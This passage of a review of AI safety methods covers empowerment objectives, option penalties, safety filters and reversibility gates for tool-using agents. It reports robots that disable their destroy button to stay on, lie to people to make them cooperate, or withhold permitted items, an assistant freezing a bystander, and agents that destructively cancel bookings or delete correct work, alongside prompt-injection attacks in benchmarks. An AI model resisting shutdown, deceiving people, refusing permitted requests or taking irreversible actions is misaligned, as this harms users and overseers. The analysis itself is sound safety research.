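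They also show that a measure based on information alone can't distinguish a working device from one that always does the wrong thing. If somebody swaps the wires in a lift so that each button leads to a different floor from the one on its label, an observer who knows the wiring can still work out which floor a passenger wanted from where the lift stopped. The mutual information between goals and outcomes is as high as before, even though passengers who trust the labels always end up on the wrong floor.

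Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count attainable goals instead. For each goal g that a person h might have, they estimate C(s,g), the discounted probability that the person would achieve it if they tried. The person's power is then

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1$$

Someone who can achieve any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ, with a suggested value of 2, gives more weight to reliable options. At that value, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth one bit, while a choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes is worth log₂(4 × (½)²), or zero.

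Because C depends on how people really behave, a robot that maximises it allows for their mistakes. For example, if someone gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the robot does best to ask for confirmation once before carrying out an order. Heitzig and Potham also say that the robot won't overwhelm people with choices. They model a person who picks the wanted item from a menu of k items with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where β describes how careful the person is. They find that the best menu has about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) items.

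This claim is weaker than it sounds. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the menu that scores highest under the formula has 19 items, and the person gets the right one only 53% of the time. With five items, they would get the right one 83% of the time, but the menu would score 1.8 bits instead of 2.4. Most people would prefer the shorter menu. A designer could bring the highest-scoring menu down to about five items by raising ζ to 5, but choosing that value requires knowing what people prefer.

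It is also unclear whether to count options that a person will never use. Heitzig and Potham draw on the economist Amartya Sen, who judges how well people live by what they are able to do. In one of Sen's examples, a person who fasts and a person who starves eat equally little, but only the first could have eaten. This example is a good reason to protect some unused options, and so is the fact that people change their minds. But the example doesn't show that a pattern of coloured lights matters as much as a meal. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting goals by how likely the person is to have them, which would require the robot to learn about people's goals after all. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't recommend either measure, or their own, as a safe objective by itself.

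### When people's options conflict

Helping one person can take options from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in small gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. One kind of assistant learned to raise the user's effective empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and helped with it. Yang and colleagues then measured whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that moved at random. Each figure gives the share of 100 randomly generated layouts in which this happened:

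| What the assistant can do | Raising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues count any loss, however small, so a rate near 50% would be unsurprising even if the assistant helped bystanders as often as it hurt them. The 96% rate is much harder to dismiss. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's goal. The other assistant had less reason to do so because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would wander.

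Some losses came from inaction. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it wouldn't have helped the user. In another, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run.

The obvious fix is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 other layouts. The user's assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned more reward, but the user earned less. This approach also requires someone to decide how much each person counts, and the assistant has to know what each bystander can do.

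Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show how much can depend on the weights. In one example, an agent can take a shortcut through someone's garden. If its caring coefficient for the garden's owner is 0, it walks through, and if the coefficient is 1, it goes around. If the coefficient is 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, and a third agent then has to take the longer route too.

Heitzig and Potham want to protect the people with the least power. They combine everyone's power into

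$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The 2025 paper sets ξ to 1. If each person can achieve k goals with certainty, the robot then tries to keep the sum of everyone's 1/k small. Reducing a person's options from two to one, which leaves them no choice, adds ½ to the sum. Giving one other person who already has two options any number of extra ones always subtracts less than ½.

But gains to two other people can outweigh the loss. Three people with two options each give a sum of 1.5. The robot will leave the first with one option if that gives the other two five options each, because the sum falls to 1.4. The 2026 paper includes a general rule that the combined gains of up to 2^ξ − 1 others in the same position cannot outweigh the loss of one person's last choice. For this to hold against the gains of a million people, ξ would have to be about 20, and the robot would then ignore almost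 everyone except those with the fewest options.

### Reasons to stay on and to manage people

A robot that increases people's options has a new reason to resist shutdown, because people can do less without its help. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. They find that it will usually leave the pause button working, unless people rely on the robot too much or would pause it too often. In most cases it will disable the destroy button.

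Suppose the owner can bring about any of 16 results with the robot's help and 8 without it. If she can also choose whether the robot is on or off, she has 24 options in total. She keeps all 24 if she can restart the robot after a pause. If the robot disables the destroy button, she has 16, and if she presses the button, she has 8 from then on. With Heitzig and Potham's remaining parameters set to 1, the robot tries to minimize the average of 1/k over time, where k is the number of options she has. It therefore disables the button if it expects that it would otherwise be out of action for more than a quarter of the time.

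The result is different for a robot that only has to avoid taking options away:

| What the robot has to do | If it allows its destruction | If it disables the button |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the owner's long-term power | 1/k rises to 1/8 | 1/k is 1/16 |
| Preserve what she could do at the start | She loses 16 combinations | She loses 8 combinations |
| Preserve what she could do without any robot | She loses nothing | She loses 8 combinations |

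Only the last rule gives the robot no reason to resist. That rule's baseline is a world without the robot, in which the owner has 8 results to choose from, and destroying the robot returns her to those 8. Disabling the button takes away the 8 combinations in which no robot is running. So a rule that counts people's options removes the motive for self-preservation only if it also gives the robot no credit for the options it has added.

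Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' agents can have a different reason to keep going. They take other people's prospects into account only when they finish, so an agent that has done damage may avoid the penalty by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this won't happen if the agent loses some reward at every step, doesn't discount future rewards and always has a way to finish.

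An agent that increases human power may also start to manage people. Heitzig and Potham expect it to hand over something dangerous only if it believes that the person most probably won't come to harm with it. Withholding poison from a child would probably be right, but the agent might also refuse to give an adult a rope for climbing a mountain. They also expect it to deceive people when false beliefs would help them cooperate. Suppose the residents of a snowed-in street would each shovel only if the others did. The agent could falsely tell each of them that all the others had agreed. The street would soon be clear, and everyone could go to more places.

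Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that such effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase total human power as the formula measures it. That is a poor defence, because the formula is what we are trying to assess. As a practical remedy, they also suggest penalising the robot for differences between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts, which would give it a reason to tell the residents the truth.

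A rule that only preserves options removes much of this incentive, because the robot gains nothing by clearing the street. Heitzig and Potham mention that a designer could use their measure this way, by forbidding the robot to let long-term human power fall below its starting level, but they warn that this constraint may be impossible to satisfy. The starting level is also the wrong baseline if people already depend on the robot, as the table shows.

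Even the baseline without a robot creates a difficulty when the robot has replaced a hospital's night nurse. Switching the robot off leaves patients with fewer options than they would have had with the nurse, so the robot has a reason to stay on until a nurse arrives. The hospital would probably welcome this on an ordinary night, but not if it were switching the robot off because the robot had become dangerous.

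## Using a list and an option penalty together

The robot's designer anticipated that it could fall down the stairs but forgot that it could break the vase. A safety filter guards against the fall and an option penalty guards against breaking the vase, so the obvious plan is to use both. A single trip across the house shows when using both does more than using either alone.

### Three routes across the house

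Suppose the robot earns 10 points for crossing the house and loses 1 point per step. Route A takes two steps along the edge of the stairs, with a 10% chance that the robot falls and never arrives. Route B takes four steps and breaks the vase. Route C takes six steps and harms nothing. The option penalty is relative reachability, applied once and measured from the starting state. As before, it is 0.476 for a broken vase and 0.976 for a fall. Route A's expected penalty is a tenth of the penalty for a fall, or about 0.098.

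| Route | Expected return | With β = 5 | With β = 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2 steps, 10% chance of a fall | 7 | 6.51 | 3.97 |
| B: 4 steps, broken vase | 6 | 3.62 | −8.76 |
| C: 6 steps, no harm | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With no safeguard, the robot takes A. If the filter lists only falling as unsafe, it blocks A, and the robot takes B and breaks the vase because B is the best route left. With the option penalty alone, B becomes worse than C once β exceeds 4.2, but A remains better than both until β reaches about 30.7. Between those values, the penalty protects the vase, but the robot still takes A and risks falling on the stairs. With the filter and any β above 4.2, the robot takes C.

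This result depends on the fall being unlikely. The expected penalty is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a rare disaster adds little to it. If the chance of falling were 1%, the robot would keep taking A until β reached about 400. The filter in this example rules out any chance of a fall, but if the designer allowed a 10% risk, the robot would go back to A.

At β = 31, the penalty alone is enough for crossing the house. But the designer can't just raise β that high, because the same robot also has to fry an egg for 4.5 points, and it does that only if β is below about 9.2. (Adding the egg to the state description hardly changes the thresholds for the three routes.)

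The second safeguard could also be a separate penalty for falling. With β = 5, a penalty of 26 points would make A worse than C. The safeguard needs to penalize falling separately from the loss of options in general. A filter in effect makes this penalty infinite, so the designer doesn't have to recalculate it whenever the delivery becomes more valuable or the fall less likely.

The example also deliberately leaves the vase off the list. If the designer had listed it, the filter alone would have made the robot choose C. The result also depends on C being available as a harmless route. Without it, the robot with both safeguards would break the vase at any β below 12.6 and stay where it is at any higher value. Neither safeguard would prevent a harm that is not on the list and removes few or no options. For example, if a fourth route took three steps and woke a sleeping baby, the robot would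 take it.

### Making the two work together

The filter limits which actions the robot may take, and the penalty helps choose among them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which studies how an AI system could learn to care for someone and keep doing so, describes a similar principle from Bajgar and Horenovsky. They want AI systems to recognise plans that risk violating people's rights, with no other goal ever overruling that check. The paper's own design vetoes actions using a safety set computed backwards from failures, as in control engineering, except that the failures are harms to the person in the system's care. For a system that starts in a state where it can no longer rule out harm, the paper gives the lowest limit on harm that the system can still guarantee.

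Constraints don't correct a bad reward function. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an agent can satisfy every constraint and still earn its reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. The paper suggests pairing constraints with a second method that allows for errors in the reward. In the house, the option penalty is that second method, because it makes up for a reward function that ignores the vase.

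The designer also has to decide what the filter does when it takes over. A last-resort filter picks the action with the best safety value, so the robot may swerve away from the stairs and into the vase. The option penalty can't prevent this, because the filter has replaced the action that the penalty favoured. A better filter would pick whichever action loses the fewest options while keeping the robot safe.

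The robot should also learn or plan with the filter in place. If it learned to cross the house without the filter, and the filter was added only afterward, it would set off along route A and get stuck at the edge of the stairs, where the filter would reject its next step. A robot that learns or plans with the filter can choose route C before it moves.

A list can also repair a known fault in the penalty. When the penalty uses the starting state as its baseline and β is 10, the robot saves 4.76 points by disabling its off-switch. The designer could add "switch disabled" to the failure set, and the filter would then block that action. But the robot would still have the incentive, and it could act on it in a way nobody listed, such as shutting the door on its owner. The designer should therefore also change the baseline, which removes the incentive.

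The designer must still choose β. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) automatically adjust the weight of a penalty like AUP's to keep violations near a chosen rate, but someone first has to define what counts as a violation.

### Permission lists for software agents

Many current agents work on computers. A language model proposes calls to *tools*, functions that read a file, send an email or book a flight, and the software around the model carries them out. Designers of such agents rarely have a model of the environment to compute a doomed set from, so they block named dangers with permission lists and preserve options by checking whether an action can be undone.

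*Agentao* (2026) describes a typical permission system, which allows each proposed call, denies it or asks the user. The rules come in layers, from fixed safety checks and restrictions for the current task to the user's own rules and the defaults for each tool. The layers keep a general permission, such as "this agent may edit files", from cancelling a specific ban. The house example has no equivalent of asking the user, which lets a person weigh the harm against the task when a case arises, so the designer doesn't have to settle every case in advance with a single number.

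A list of permitted tools is often too coarse. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to use a tool for sending money and can therefore send it to anyone, including a recipient whose details an attacker has planted on a web page. To prevent this, *ToolFence* has a separate language model turn the user's request into limits on particular details, such as the recipient. This model runs before the task begins and sees only the request and the tool definitions, so text from a web page can't influence it.

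Each added detail gives the designer more to specify. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes limits on which tools an agent can see, when it may call them, what it may pass to them, how much data it gets back and what it may delegate to other agents. The review argues that researchers should measure wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. *ToolGuardian* (2026) uses logical rules that always give the same answer for the same facts, but warns that a missing exception or an incomplete fact can still produce a bad decision.

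A permission list also applies to one call at a time, but harm can come from several calls together. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with €1,500 to book a trip. It books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, which puts the total over budget, so the agent cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so the user has lost €900 and has no trip.

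If the cheapest hotel costs €700, paying for the flight puts the agent in a doomed set because it can no longer complete the trip within budget, just as a car too close to a wall can no longer stop in time. A filter would need the prices and effects of all the tools to detect this in advance. A simpler check would detect that the flight is non-refundable and have the agent ask the user before paying.

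### Grading actions by how well they can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a common scale for such checks, which they call Reversibility Classes:

| Class | What is possible afterwards | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing has changed | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then tell the user |
| R2 | The agent can reach an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
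| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | Never act without approval |

A call belongs in R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A call's class can depend on its details as well as on the tool it uses. Calls that the software doesn't recognise go into R4, so the agent has to ask before making them.

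Waghmare and Sufi graded 536 tools on 20 servers. They put 333 in R0 and 115 in R4. They then took 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two public benchmarks and calculated where their rules would have stopped to ask for approval. In 949 of these runs, the researchers who built the benchmark had planted instructions from an imaginary attacker in the material that the agent read. The attack reached its goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of them Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible:

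| Rule | Attack actions stopped, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Successful ordinary runs with no request, out of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Reversibility Classes with a session guard | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |

The *session guard* records whether the agent has read any data. If it has, the guard classifies any later call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. The gain of 11 attack actions depends entirely on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, the figure fell back to 18. The improvement came from listing one more danger rather than from better measuring what the agent could undo.

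The new rule adds only nine approval requests to those of the read/write rule, but both rules would have interrupted about 85% of the ordinary runs that originally succeeded. A user who has to approve actions that often may soon stop reading the requests.

The evidence is also thin. Nobody ran an agent with the gate switched on, so the study can't show whether users would have refused the attacks or whether the agents would have found another way. The grades come from a small preprint, and AI tools helped draft them. One of the two researchers reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 ratings he settled on, 75 matched the original grades and 67 were higher. There are no independent ratings, so it's unknown how many of the 536 grades are right.

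### Searching for an inverse action

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for assessing whether each tool call can be undone. A person first records how the tools in a given field relate to each other, for example that one tool exactly reverses another, or compensates for it with some loss. When the agent proposes a call that would change something, the software searches these records for a sequence of calls that would undo it. Each step is scored between 0 and 1, and the sequence takes the lowest score among its steps. The software refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

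When a step makes up for an action with some loss, the score is the person's confidence in the record multiplied by one minus the loss. With a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.81 and the agent can take the action. If the loss is 0.2, the score drops to 0.72 and the agent can't take it.

Kang and colleagues tested six language models as customer service agents for a simulated airline, a shop and a telephone company. Mean task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. The airline results look best, with gains of 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models. In the shop, gpt-oss-120B's reward fell from 0.46 to 0.21. *POLAR* mostly blocked returns and exchanges there because it treated them as irreversible effects on the outside world, even though customers may have been entitled to request them.

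Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search. In one version, Kang and colleagues kept only the records of exact inverses. The airline has none, so this version blocked almost every change. It raised a small model's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Weak agents may simply do better on these tasks when something stops them from changing bookings. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations and that task reward doesn't measure prevented harm. *POLAR* also never tests the inverse it finds, so a good score doesn't prove that the undo would work.

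### Stopping before irreversible calls

Agents need some check of this kind because they often act first and notice the problem afterwards. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. In one version the agent should act, and in the other it should refuse or ask a question. The best of the 17 models tested handled both versions correctly in only 59.5% of pairs. In a typical failure, the agent cancelled a customer's flight before finding out that no suitable replacement was available. It then reported the problem, but the customer no longer had a seat.

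Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested a gate against a different mistake, in which an agent "fixes" work that was already correct. In each of their 365 tasks, the agent reads a false claim, in a message, a file or its own notes, that a correct piece of work caused a problem. In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, acknowledged that there was no replacement but removed the certificate anyway, which cut off secure access to the site.

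Mao and colleagues' gate blocks deletions, rollbacks and similar calls until the agent cites new evidence that the gate can check or a user confirms a second time. They tested it on two models, each in four software environments. The agents damaged correct work in 41.89% of runs without the gate and 11.91% with it, a reduction of about 72%. A written instruction to cite the same kind of evidence, with no gate to enforce it, reduced the rate to 13.15%. Most of the benefit may therefore come from making the agent look for evidence rather than from blocking its calls.

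The accusations in these tests are always false, so a gate that blocked every correction would get a perfect score. The results don't show how much the gate would delay a necessary repair. The gate also offers little protection if the person who made the false accusation confirms the deletion.

### The list behind the reversibility check

The option penalty in the house relied on a map of which states lead to which. Nobody has such a map for email, bank accounts and shared files, so the designers of software agents write down this information tool by tool. Waghmare and Sufi grade tools, Kang and colleagues record inverses, and Liu and colleagues sort 541 tools in advance by whether they look something up, verify something or commit to a change. The result is again a list, but of actions and their remedies instead of harms.

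A list of labeled tools is probably easier to write than a list of harms. A label on a tool that deletes files covers every file, including files nobody thought about, while a list of harms would have to name the files that matter. One list of tools can also serve many tasks, and leaving a tool out does no damage if the software stops to ask about unknown tools. A wrong entry is more dangerous. In *POLAR*, for example, if someone records how to undo a call but forgets that it also has an irreversible effect, the software may let the call through.

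Tool makers could supply the labels. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, has optional fields for marking a tool as read-only or destructive. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled 400 servers that run on a user's own machine. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no such labels. Trofimov and Novikov looked at 98,291 tools on remote servers, where the fields were common but too crude, because they can't record how to reverse a tool's effects or what that would cost.

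Training a model to recognise irreversible actions doesn't remove the need for labels either. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) labelled each tool in a simulated office by its effect and trained small models to ask before destructive calls. The models learned to do this well with the office tools, but did it much less reliably in an online shop with new tools. They had apparently learned the names of the dangerous tools, which amounts to another list. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

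Some actions, such as closing a browser tab, also have no fixed label, because whether they can be reversed depends on the circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi typed a draft into a plain text box, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore function. The draft came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. When they used a rich text editor instead, the draft was lost in all three. These results seem to conflict with *Revisable by Design* (2026), which treats the share of a task's actions that an agent can reverse as something its tools determine before work begins.

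### Undoing the agent's work without undoing a colleague's

Saving a copy of a file before an agent changes it seems to make the change reversible. The trouble starts when somebody else edits the file before anyone discovers the agent's mistake. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of recovering, each on four test files:

| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore it only if nobody has edited the file since | Merge the versions |
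|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Mistake removed | Mistake removed | Mistake removed |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Left for a person to sort out | Mistake removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work erased | Left for a person to sort out | Left for a person to sort out |

The baseline problem comes up again here. Restoring the saved copy returns the file to its starting state, which deletes the colleague's paragraph because it wasn't there at the start. A merge is meant to produce the file that would exist if the agent had never touched it, which is the inaction baseline. Software can sometimes construct that file by comparing the old versions it keeps, but nobody can do the same for a room in which several people have moved the furniture.

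A test that only compares the result with the starting state would count the worst outcome as a success. In another experiment, the agent created a database table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its starting state but also destroyed the new row. In Git, a version control system, the undo command removed a colleague's later contribution from the branch and left the agent's in place.

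Even a perfect merge can't always produce the document that would have existed without the agent. The colleague may have written the new paragraph in reply to the agent's mistaken one, in which case removing the mistaken paragraph leaves a reply to text that is no longer there.

### What other people have already seen

The same difficulty is much worse when information leaves the system. An agent can delete a message it has posted, but people who have read it still know what it said, and no backup can change that. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put deliberate disclosure in R4, and their scheme doesn't let anyone lower the class for a particular installation. Kovalenko and Redchych likewise class sending an email as destructive, even though it deletes nothing and adds a message to the mailbox.

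The boundary isn't always clear. Changing a shared calendar may notify everyone invited. Waghmare and Sufi ignore the notification and grade such a change by how well the agent can restore the calendar. They think disagreement about cases like this explains some of the higher ratings in their review.

People can also act on what they have learned. Trofimov and Novikov describe a company that sends an offer to a supplier and then withdraws it. Withdrawing the offer doesn't reverse what the supplier has already done in response. An apology or a refund may make up for some of the damage, but it is a new action with its own effects, and it can be a mistake. If a payment request times out, for example, the agent may not know whether the payment went through, and an automatic refund could return money that nobody had paid.

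Users may not realise how few effects an undo button can reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) presents a system that operates apps on a user's behalf and shows, before a rollback, which steps it can reverse and which effects will remain. For instance, it can follow a mistaken notification with a cancellation, but it can't reverse a completed financial settlement. Showing these limits doesn't reverse anything itself, but it keeps the user from relying on a recovery that won't happen.

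A safer approach is to delay an action's effect. Trofimov and Novikov suggest tools that give a price without booking, run an action as a rehearsal or hold a reservation for a limited time. An agent could likewise leave an email as a draft until the rest of the task is settled. During the delay, both the user and the agent keep their options, and nobody has to invent a remedy. But an agent negotiating a price can't find out how the other side will respond without revealing its offer.
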